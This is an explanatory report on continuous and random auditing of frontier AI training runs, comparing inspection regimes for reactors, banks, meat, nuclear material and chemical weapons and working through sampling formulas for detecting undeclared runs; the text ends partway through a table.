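# Continuous and random auditing of frontier AI training runs

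## What a training run is and what an auditor would check

In an audit of AI training runs, a party outside the company checks what an AI developer trains, on how many chips and by what process. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, or trains an existing one further, by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Continuous auditing uses instruments or record-keeping throughout a run. In random auditing, the auditor examines chips, records or buildings at times the company cannot predict. Both depend on the physical scale of large runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months and leave evidence in electricity use, cables, storage and what employees know.

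The developer is the company that trains the model, the operator runs the data centre, and the auditor checks their claims. Computer scientists usually call the operator the "prover" and the auditor the "verifier". The developer and operator are often different firms. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. When a developer rents hardware, an auditor can compare its records with the operator's, but there is only one set of records when the developer runs its own data centres.

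### One run from start to finish

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a modern training run in unusual detail. The team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained six language models, the largest with about 379 billion weights. Each server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips, and each chip has its own fast link to the rest of the cluster. Other projects share the machines, so a scheduling program called Slurm assigns chips to jobs.

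In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. For each weight update, the software divides a batch of about 34 million tokens among the chips. Each chip computes predictions for its share and works out which way each weight should move to reduce the error. The chips then exchange and combine these results, and every weight changes slightly. Because the model is too big for one chip, each chip stores a slice of the weights and fetches the other slices, layer by layer, as it computes. The largest model went through 450,000 updates on 15.1 trillion tokens.

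The chips in a training run have to work in lockstep. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pre-training on 504 chips, describes hundreds of them doing this for weeks, with routine interruptions and restarts. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's software for exchanging data between chips in clusters of more than 100,000.

Because failures are routine, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights part-way through training. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) explains that a full checkpoint also holds the step number and the optimiser state. The optimiser state is the set of running averages that determine how far each weight moves next. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 updates, deleted older ones to free storage and usually kept one in every 5,000 updates.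 At those rates, a run of 450,000 updates would produce about 1,800 checkpoints, and about 90 would be kept. An auditor who wants more checkpoints must arrange for them before the run begins.

The team also restarted the run from earlier points many times. When the error jumped, they usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases they went back further, once by 4,217 updates. During one difficult stretch, they resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times. The chips therefore did a lot of work that didn't contribute to the final model, and an auditor has to be able to tell this legitimate repetition from hidden work.

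After pre-training, the model received 57,000 further updates on longer and more carefully chosen documents, and then went through reinforcement learning. In this stage the model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the attempts, and the training software makes successful behaviour more likely. A separate group of chips generates the attempts and receives new weights after each update. These chips are doing inference, which means running a model to produce answers, but their output is used directly for training, so an auditor cannot assume that a chip running inference plays no part in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records the same change of workload from pre-training, which reads prepared text, to reinforcement learning, which mixes weight updates with long task attempts, use of software tools and scoring.

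The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model in this way, then merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. Merging uses almost no compute (calculation, measured in arithmetic operations, called FLOP, or in chip-hours), so an auditor who measured only compute would miss the new model.

The finished model then answers users' requests, sometimes on the same chips. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system at WeChat that tries to save an extra checkpoint when online services reclaim chips from training. It can resume training later on a different number of chips. At the largest developers, the final training run uses a modest part of total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

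### The traces a run leaves

| Trace | During training | During inference for users |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A regular beat as chips compute and exchange in step | Irregular, following demand |
| Network traffic | Heavy exchange between chips at every update | Much less between chips; requests and answers cross the site's boundary |
| Chip memory | Weights that keep changing, plus optimiser state | Weights that stay fixed |
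| Job logs | Long jobs on many chips, with restarts | Services that grow and shrink with demand |
| Checkpoints | A dated series | One finished copy of the weights |
| Staff knowledge | People who chose the data and settings and watched the run | People who keep the service running |

Each trace of a training run has a weakness. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as a power draw that rises and falls regularly, about once a second, a pattern that inference lacks. Equipment that suppresses a narrow band of frequencies around that rhythm would remove the signal. Chip memory provides stronger evidence because the weights themselves pass through it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they hold. An inspector could later match that copy against the developer's training record, which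 contains the stored data, settings, code and checkpoints needed to repeat the run. This works only if the operator cannot alter the chips' built-in software.

### Four questions

Traces become useful once there is a statement to test them against. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that organisations confidentially declare which large clusters they own and what they compute on them. An auditor then has four things to establish:

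1. Did the operator do the declared work as stated?
2. Does the declared work meet the rules?
3. Does the declared work account for all use of the known data centres?
4. Are there hidden data centres, or hidden stocks of chips?

The first question is about false declarations. An operator might declare one set of training data and use another. The second question is separate because an honest declaration can still describe a violation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer that truthfully declares data containing prohibited biological sequences and hopes that nobody notices.

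Accounting for the known data centres is hard because a small share of their capacity can be enough to train a large model. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Diverting about 1.5% of the site's capacity for three months would be enough for one such run. Lee expected SpaceX's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI named in November 2026 as the world's largest AI data centre, to have more than twice Fairwater's capacity by the end of the year.

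Ordinary bookkeeping is far less precise than that. The ledger in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) adds up to roughly 53,000 chip-hours for the released model and excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. Leaving these out is reasonable when describing a model, but an auditor who wants to show that nothing else ran needs to know the chips' total capacity and how nearly all of it was used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) relies on the same reasoning. If enough random checks confirm the declared work, the chips had no time left for anything else.

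These checks don't help if the prohibited run uses chips the auditor doesn't know about, whether in a separate building or in an undeclared part of a known one.

A verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose an auditor has a 90% chance of catching a false declaration, a broken rule or an unexplained use of known chips, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A rational cheat would build the hidden data centre, so the detection probability for the whole scheme is 30%. Baker and colleagues point out that someone could also split the work between spare capacity at a known site and a hidden site, staying just under the limit at each. They suggest allowing a margin, for instance by testing each part against half the overall limit. They restrict their analysis to work that needs thousands of advanced chips for several months, and describe six layers of verification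 that use chips, external devices and people to carry out the checks.

### Audits, inspections and evaluations

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading developers, distinguishes between terms that people often use loosely. An evaluation measures properties of a model or an organisation, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as a figure for training compute. An audit is a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and it may include both evaluations and verification. Inspection here means the part of an audit that must be done on site, such as counting chips, following cables or removing a component for testing.

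The difference matters most for model evaluation, the best-developed of these activities. Even perfect tests of every model the developer hands over give no information about a model it kept back.

Timing is a separate choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends assessing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, conducting reviews when triggered by events such as a training run or a release, and using continuous automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Random checks make auditing less predictable and work well with continuous recording. In Shavit's design, the chips keep logs all the time, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips.

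Annual visits are poorly suited to auditing training because a whole run can fit between two of them. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to expect that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Post-training for the largest K2 model, which covers everything after the 57,000 further updates, took 13.3 days.

### Whom the auditor may face

The amount of checking needed depends on what the operator is prepared to do. Many operators will be honest but have incomplete logs and unexplained restarts. Others may cut corners under commercial pressure. Shavit designs for a harder case, the "covert adversary", which would gain from breaking the rule but does so only if it can still appear compliant. One example is a government that has signed an agreement and wants to keep its benefits. Such a government may also have professional hackers and influence over chip supply.

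Much depends on this assumption. An adversary that cares about appearances has to let inspectors in, because refusing would look like guilt, and a high enough chance of discovery can deter it. Neither is true of a state that is ready to leave the agreement. Within a country, the auditor is usually in a stronger position, because a regulator can require a company to keep records and punish it for violations.

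*Frontier AI Auditing* divides this range into four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and auditors largely accept the company's statements. At the second level, auditors gather direct evidence for months but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, and would miss an undisclosed training run. At the third, they have continuous access for years and should detect major undisclosed runs if compute is accounted for well enough. Only the fourth level assumes determined deception, including altered hardware, and it involves regular unannounced inspections. The paper estimates that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, it judged the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

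### Two rules and the evidence they need

Consider first a rule that developers must report every run above a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates a run's compute, where it can, either from the size of the model and its data or from the number of chips and the time they ran. The usual approximation for the first method is

compute ≈ 6 × weights in use × tokens.

The six stands for two operations per weight when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the software works out the corrections. The largest K2 model uses only about 23.6 billion of its weights for any one token, so pre-training on 15.1 trillion tokens comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (For scale, Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in its records, at about 5 × 10²⁶.) At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the K2 run would take 1.5 million chip-hours,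 or 2,000 chips for a month. An auditor can calculate the FLOP total from the developer's records and test the chip-hours against job logs and power readings, and a large gap would need an explanation.

The auditor also needs evidence of where a run began. The K2 Team trained its largest model in two phases, restarting the step counter for the second and keeping only the weights. In a job log, the phases could look like two separate runs of about 1.0 and 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the reporting threshold were 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the combined run would have to be reported, but the phases would fall below the threshold if counted separately. Comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that do not reveal the underlying data, could show that the second phase started from the first phase's final checkpoint.

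The other rule is that no developer may start a large run without approval. Approval, unlike a report, has to come before the run, so the auditor needs a plan filed in advance and early evidence of what the chips are doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which developers notify their government or an international body before training, and the company that supplies the chips checks the notice before granting access. The board notes that this could grow into a licensing system. The arrangement works less well when the developer and chip supplier are the same company, because no separate firm checks the notice.

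Even if developers need approval before starting a large run, a developer with approval for one run may start a different one, and in its first hours a large run can look much like the many experiments running alongside it. An auditor has to compare the data, settings and scale of the actual run with the plan while there is still time to stop it. Shavit points out that once a prohibited run has finished, people can copy its weights without being detected.

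## How inspectors work in nuclear power, banking, food and chemicals

A rule requiring developers to get approval before a large training run would closely resemble American meat inspection, in which a government inspector must examine cattle and pigs before they can be slaughtered for food. Reactors, banks and chemical plants also have inspectors, but their rights of entry and the consequences when they find problems differ. American inspectors of meat, reactors and banks get their powers from national law. International inspectors of nuclear material and chemical weapons work under treaties and can enter a country only while its government lets them in.

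### Meat

U.S. Department of Agriculture inspectors must examine every animal of the covered species before it enters a slaughterhouse, and plants must slaughter diseased animals separately (21 U.S.C. § 603). Inspectors must also examine every carcass, and the plant must destroy any they condemn (21 U.S.C. § 604). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of how independent evaluators could work inside AI companies, notes that a plant may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. The department can therefore halt slaughter at a plant by withdrawing its inspectors.

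Meat inspectors are always at the plant and examine every animal before and after slaughter, so this regime involves no sampling or surprise visits. Large training runs are few enough that a regulator could examine each one in the same way. But a meat inspector sees the whole animal before slaughter, whereas someone approving a training run sees only a plan. The analogy is weaker still for the second examination, of the carcass, which corresponds to testing the finished model. A plant can destroy a condemned carcass, but by the time a regulator condemns a model, copies of its weights may already be elsewhere.

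### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and has them choose what to check, because they can't check every valve and pump. The NRC started this "resident inspector" programme in 1978. In 2022 it had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at every plant and others at fuel factories and construction sites.

The federal rule on access, 10 CFR 50.70, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the company to give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. The suggested size is 250 square feet at a site with one reactor. Once inspectors have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules, they have immediate access to the plant on the same terms as regular employees. At power reactors, staff may not tell anyone that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, so even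 inspectors permanently based at a plant can take people by surprise.

On an ordinary day, a resident inspector might visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch a test or repair and check that the company has fixed earlier problems. Employees can bring safety concerns to the inspectors directly. For factories that handle the most sensitive nuclear fuel, the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets a target of at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, at weekends and on holidays, and inspectors should avoid any predictable pattern. The same rules allow a factory with a single resident inspector to go ten working days without one on site, up from six before 2025.

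Inspectors see only a small part of what a reactor's staff do. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July, they inspect the equipment and activities that matter most for safety, which the agency calls a "smart" sample, instead of a statistically random sample. The rationale is that a company that handles the most important items well probably has sound procedures in general. That inference is fair when the operator wants the plant to be safe, but it is poor when the operator is deceptive, because a developer hiding a training run would put it wherever the auditor thought the risk was low. An AI auditor who expects deception therefore needs to choose at least some of what to inspect truly at random.

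The NRC gives each finding a colour. As Power Magazine explains, green means very low significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high, and every colour except green leads to extra inspections. The NRC combines the findings with performance figures that the plants report themselves and places each reactor in one of the five columns of its *Action Matrix*. This table links the columns to responses that range from meetings with management to an order to shut the plant.

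The NRC's earlier rating system shows that inspectors can be on site and know about a problem without much being done about it. According to *Reactor Oversight Process*, an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, the NRC used to rate each reactor about once every two years and could put poor performers on a "Watch List". The system provided for little beyond observation after that. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the system's last ten years on the list. Resident inspectors worked at American plants throughout that decade, so a shortage of people on site can't explain Dresden's long stay. The system lacked an obligation to respond. Its replacement, introduced in 2000, rates every reactor every three months and requires a stronger response at each lower rating level.

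An AI regulator could copy this fairly directly by deciding in advance how to respond to, say, an unexplained gap in the chip logs. It might first demand records, then inspect, then suspend the run. It would need a shorter timetable, because a large run can be over in three months.

Inspectors who spend years at one plant may also grow too close to the people they inspect. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, inspectors spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, and managers record a judgement of each inspector's objectivity in the annual review. Replacing an inspector has a drawback, since the new one has to learn the plant. In June 2026, the NRC raised the limit on how long an inspector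 may stay at the fuel factories from seven years to ten.

The agency is also reducing inspection. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes a March 2026 vote that, together with other reductions made or proposed, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%. The two resident inspectors will stay, but some other inspections will be done remotely when documents and interviews are enough. Plants will also take over running their own security drills by 2028, with the NRC observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC justifies its cuts to routine inspection by citing 25 years of safe operation and improving performance. No AI developer has a comparable record, so the present level of reactor inspection is probably a poor guide to how much inspection a new AI regime would need.

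Two resident inspectors in a data centre could usefully count racks, notice new cables and talk to staff, which remote auditors can't easily do. But while a reactor's condition shows on its control room instruments, a hall full of chips looks the same whichever model it is training. The inspectors would need records to learn what the chips are computing.

### Banks

Bank examiners already depend on records, because most of what a bank owns exists as entries in its books. Section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code requires the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, to have examiners inspect each bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. Examiners may look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question people under oath. A separate statute requires at least one full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Charnock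 and colleagues report that the Comptroller's office keeps examiners on site continuously at the largest banks, those with assets above $500 billion.

Bank examination reports are normally confidential, so the threat of publishing one can serve as a sanction. According to the text of the law on the Federal Reserve's website, if a bank has not acted on the examiners' recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller may publish the report after giving 90 days' notice. Other statutes provide for binding orders and, for a failing bank, closure. Keeping reports confidential by default might also suit AI developers with trade secrets to protect.

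Charnock and colleagues describe how a bank inspected by the European Central Bank must give the visiting team a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant computer systems. The scope and timetable of the inspection are fixed beforehand. In the United States, certain senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. An AI developer could offer an auditor nearly all of this now, including the room, the read-only account and a waiting period before the auditor joins a competitor.

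Of the five regimes, bank examination most resembles what an auditor of training runs would do day to day. Either job involves reading internal records, testing whether the company's own controls work and relying on staff to explain the records. Both bank examiners and auditors can also focus on the largest firms, using assets as the threshold for banks and compute for developers.

Bank examination is a weaker model for AI auditing when somebody falsifies the records. Nearly every entry in a bank's books involves another party, such as a borrower, a depositor or another bank, and an examiner can check the entry against that party's own record. A developer with its own data centre has no such counterpart, so the auditor needs a second record from elsewhere, such as a power meter or a device on the network cables. Bank examiners also start with a list of licensed banks and don't usually search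 for secret ones, whereas an AI auditor has to worry about undeclared data centres.

Financial regulators also find false records by paying insiders for information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds shared $83 million after the firm settled for $415 million in 2016. Training runs involve enough staff to make the same approach worth trying, though a determined government could stop its employees from contacting an outside body.

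### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It cannot keep staff permanently at every site. In 2018, its system of checks, called safeguards, covered 1,314 facilities and other locations. Its staff spent 13,612 days in the field that year, an average of about ten days per location, though the time is spread very unevenly. Instruments do much of the monitoring when staff are away.

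The basis of the system is an account of the material, much like a stock-take. Each facility declares what it holds, receives and sends out, and inspectors check the figures by counting items, weighing them and measuring their radiation. For any period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of material a facility has on record with the amount measured. Measurements have errors, so inspectors have to decide whether a small difference is measurement error or a sign that material was diverted. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb (eight kilograms for plutonium). It had 212,814 significant quantities under safeguards in 2018, so an error of 0.1% on the total would be more than 200 of them.

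The agency therefore tries not to remeasure everything at each visit. After inspectors measure material, they put a seal on its container and a camera in the room, and if the seal is intact next time, the old measurement still holds. The 2018 figures include 24,800 seals, 1,563 cameras and 1,097 systems that measure material without damaging it, and 137 facilities were under remote monitoring. Inspectors also collected 481 environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. People still have to check the equipment, and the IAEA has a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly travel to sites. In 2021, its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals.

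Short-notice visits add some unpredictability. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* lists 3,011 verifications that year, including 183 cases of "complementary access", which lets inspectors enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes with as little as two hours' notice. The agency also uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan visits. The IAEA (2025) reported about the same number of inspections in 2024, more than 3,000, at over 1,300 facilities in 190 states.

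IAEA inspections depend on the consent of the state being inspected. Inspectors at declared facilities may go only to agreed "strategic points", the state may send escorts with them, and it can object to individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. The agency cannot shut down facilities. Its director general reports to a board of governments, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. After Iran withheld access, the head of the IAEA (2025) told the board in November that the agency had been unable to reach the country's enriched uranium for five months and had verified nothing at the sites damaged in military attacks, although it had inspected some other facilities.

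Proposals for international oversight of AI often take the IAEA as their model, and part of the method does carry over. An auditor can draw up a similar account for chips:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared work − idle time.

The account would have to be very accurate, because a small share of a large site is enough for a big training run. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count, tag and seal them in place.

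The IAEA's methods are much better suited to finding out how many chips a country has, and where, than to finding out what those chips are doing. A stock-take can reveal that enriched uranium is missing, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays where it was. An unbroken seal on a container of plutonium is strong evidence that the contents haven't changed, whereas a server behind an unbroken seal can load new software through its network cable in minutes. Nuclear inspectors can also tell from a measurement whether material is suitable for weapons, while an AI chip can switch from forecasting the weather to training a prohibited model without any physical change to the chip.

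### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, June 2026). Member states declare their relevant plants, and inspectors visit to check whether activity there matches the declaration. The OPCW picks some of the commercial plants at random.

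The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for the "challenge inspection", which on paper is the strongest right of entry in any of these regimes. Any member may demand an inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Inspectors can arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council, within 12 hours of the request, can stop the inspection. Yet no member has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to the politics of publicly accusing another government, which governments don't do when a great power protects the suspect.

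Even a successful challenge would be of limited use for AI. To protect secrets, the convention lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before the inspectors enter. That is reasonable when they are looking for nerve gas, but in a data centre it would hide the evidence they need.

A chemical inspector can take a sample and find out what is in it, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which no laboratory test can settle. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that chemical inspectors have an easier question to answer because sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since some chemicals also have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one step, and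 the OPCW has long had to inspect ordinary factories that handle such chemicals.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Presence | Randomness | Automation | Power to stop operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US meat | Inspector present throughout slaughter | None; every animal examined | Low | Immediate: no inspector, no slaughter |
| US reactors | At least two resident inspectors per plant | Unannounced arrivals; samples chosen by risk | Moderate: reported performance figures, some remote inspection | NRC can order a shutdown |
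| US banks | Continuous at the largest banks, periodic at others | Comptroller can add examinations at any time | Low: mostly records and interviews | Publication of reports; binding orders under other laws |
| IAEA | Visits, about ten days per location in 2018 | Some visits at 24 or even two hours' notice | High: seals, cameras, sensors, remote data | None; reports to its board |
| OPCW | Visits to declared plants | Some plants picked at random; challenge inspections never used | Low | None; reports to member states |

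The American regulators, unlike the treaty bodies, can interrupt business. A national AI regulator could therefore borrow from the reactor and bank rules and make inspectors' access a condition of operating. An international regulator would start with the IAEA's weaknesses and would have to compensate with instruments and early warning.

### A monitoring network that triggers inspections

Andersson Sundén and colleagues reach a similar view from a study of 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two countries nearly always (95% of the time) have each side inspect the other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties with many members use inspectors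 from an international institution 47% of the time, compared with 5% for two-party treaties. Those institutions rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

For AI, they propose a new organisation whose staffing and industry involvement would be modelled on the OPCW's. Its main instrument would be a global monitoring network that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, along with measurements that operators volunteer. Inspectors would also make routine visits to the largest facilities, and would go elsewhere when a member state asked or the network detected something unusual. Certain anomalies in the use of compute would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This is the most useful part of the proposal, because the need to make an accusation is the reason nobody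 has used the challenge inspection.

The technical model for the network is the monitoring system of the nuclear test-ban organisation, which has 337 facilities around the world. The shock from an underground explosion travels through the earth to instruments in other countries, and the state that set it off cannot stop it. But most of the signals from a training run stay inside the building or on a national grid, where the host controls the data. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could mask a data centre's electricity use or put the data centre inside a power plant, and that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations. The automatic trigger for inspections would be new to arms control. Under the test-ban treaty, a member state must request an inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council must approve it.

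The trigger would also need careful calibration, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave for later. Data centres are growing quickly, so a sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many sites that had merely installed more chips. A less sensitive one would miss a run that used a few per cent of a large site. As with any treaty, a government could still turn the inspectors away at the border, though it would find it harder to dismiss an inspection triggered by a fixed rule as a rival's accusation.

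Staffing may be just as difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years, and already loses expertise as a result. AI inspectors who stayed would have to keep relearning the job, because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work.

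Wasil and colleagues think a qualified team on site could establish the size of a data centre and whether its hardware complies with the agreement, provided the trigger works and the government agrees to the inspection. To detect an unauthorised training run there, the team would probably also need chips that log their own activity.

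## Random checks compared with constant monitoring

Even if every chip logged its activity, auditors could not examine every log, because a large site holds hundreds of thousands of chips and auditors have to compare each log with the developer's training record. Random checks let them draw a conclusion about a whole site from a small sample. The sample size they need depends on how big the violation is, and the sample's usefulness depends on how long the evidence lasts and what the operator would gain by cheating.

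### Checking records

Suppose a fraction q of the operator's records are false and the auditor picks k records at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − q of landing on a true record, so the chance that all k picks do is (1 − q)^k. The auditor detects the fraud in every other case:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the example of an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 checks, the auditor has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If q is the fraction of records falsified or work diverted, a 90% chance of detection takes about 2.3/q checks and a 99% chance takes about 4.6/q. Lee's figures imply that a GPT-4-sized run would use 1.5% of Microsoft's Fairwater site. If an operator diverted that share of a site's work, 153 checks would give a 90% chance of detection and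 305 would give 99%.

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a site with a billion records needs no more checks than a site with a million if the same share is false. But a training run of fixed size accounts for a smaller share of the records at a larger site, so the number of checks needed rises in proportion to the site's size.

The formula also assumes that the operator cannot change its records after learning which ones the auditor has picked. Having the operator hand over hashes of all its records beforehand prevents this. If a check detects a false record only half the time, the auditor needs about twice as many checks.

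False alarms cause more trouble, because repeating a computation on AI chips doesn't always give exactly the same result, so a true record may fail a check. If one true record in a thousand fails by accident, 3,200 checks will produce about three failures at an honest site. The auditor would see the same number if the operator had falsified 0.1% of its records and the checks made no errors. The auditor therefore has to investigate each failure, and can't reliably detect cheating that is rarer than false alarms unless the investigation can distinguish the two.

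### Inspecting chips

Shavit applies the same reasoning to chips, which in this scheme save copies of their weights, called snapshots, at random moments. Inspectors visit a randomly chosen chip, or the operator sends its server to a neutral site. They confirm the serial number, read the log and look for signs of tampering. A single snapshot from a prohibited run is enough to expose it, so the auditor needs to find just one chip that took part and recorded something. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

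s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × M)))] × (M / T)

where

- p is the detection probability the auditor wants;
- H is the size of the run in FLOP;
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day;
- T is the length of the run in days;
- C is the number of chips the operator owns;
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day;
- M is the length of the monitoring period in days, and also the longest the auditor is willing to wait after a run ends before detecting it.

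In the formula, H / (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time. Dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip is one of them. The term 1 − e^(−f × M) is the chance that such a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. The product of these two probabilities corresponds to q in the simpler formula. The factor M / T accounts for a long run passing through several rounds of inspection.

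In this example, an operator has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the goal is a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The monitoring period is 30 days, and each chip saves an average of 0.1 snapshots per day. Using Shavit's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, an H100 performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations per day, so the run needs about 1.47 million chip-days. A chip that works on the run for all 30 days has a 95% chance of saving at least one snapshot.

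If the operator spreads the run over a year, it needs about 4,030 chips, or 4% of its stock. Each inspection then has a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and the formula gives 59.01 inspections a year, which Shavit's table rounds up to 60. If the operator instead finishes in 30 days, it needs 49,000 chips, nearly half its stock, and about 45 inspections a year are enough.

An auditor who planned for the fast run and made 45 inspections a year would have only about an 83% chance of catching the slow one. Shavit finds that stretching a run over more time lowers the detection probability by less than 5% if the run would otherwise use no more than a fifth of the operator's chips. For a run that could occupy half of them, the auditor should plan for the slow version. Using more chips for less time doesn't help operators avoid detection, because the total number of snapshots stays the same and spreading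 them over more chips makes an inspector more likely to find one.

Sixty inspections a year is a small burden for a site of that size, but Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach 2.54 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the threshold H. A snapshot taken before a run passes H can't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. An auditor who wants the guarantee to start at the legal limit has to set H to half that limit in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

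Shavit also assumes that the operator uses every chip at its full rated speed, which real training runs don't achieve. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, so the auditor would need only 23 inspections a year.

Inspections must also be independent of one another. The eight chips in a typical server work on the same job, so an auditor learns little more from all eight logs than from one. Sixty inspections therefore require roughly sixty servers, which may be in different buildings or countries. Sending them to a neutral site also keeps inspectors out of the data centre, which operators with secrets to protect may prefer.

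### The same calculation with today's chip stocks

Most of the largest developers are bigger than Shavit's example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, Colossus 2 alone now has the equivalent of 1.475 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative worldwide sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

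These figures measure capacity, and many of the chips are newer and faster than the H100. This has little effect on the calculation because a and C appear in the formula only as a product. For the same total capacity, the auditor needs the same number of inspections whether the chips are many and slow or fewer and fast, as long as each chip's chance of selection is proportional to its speed.

The world total has grown since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world total tripled in 2025, which implies that about 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents were added that year. If additions grow at the same rate in 2026, they would come to about 33 million, bringing the total to roughly 53 million by the end of the year.

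The table below shows how many inspections are needed each year for a 90% chance of detection, using Shavit's other settings and assuming the run is spread over a year. The last column is for a run about the size of Grok 4's.

| Chips covered | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's example | 100,000 | 60 | 15 |
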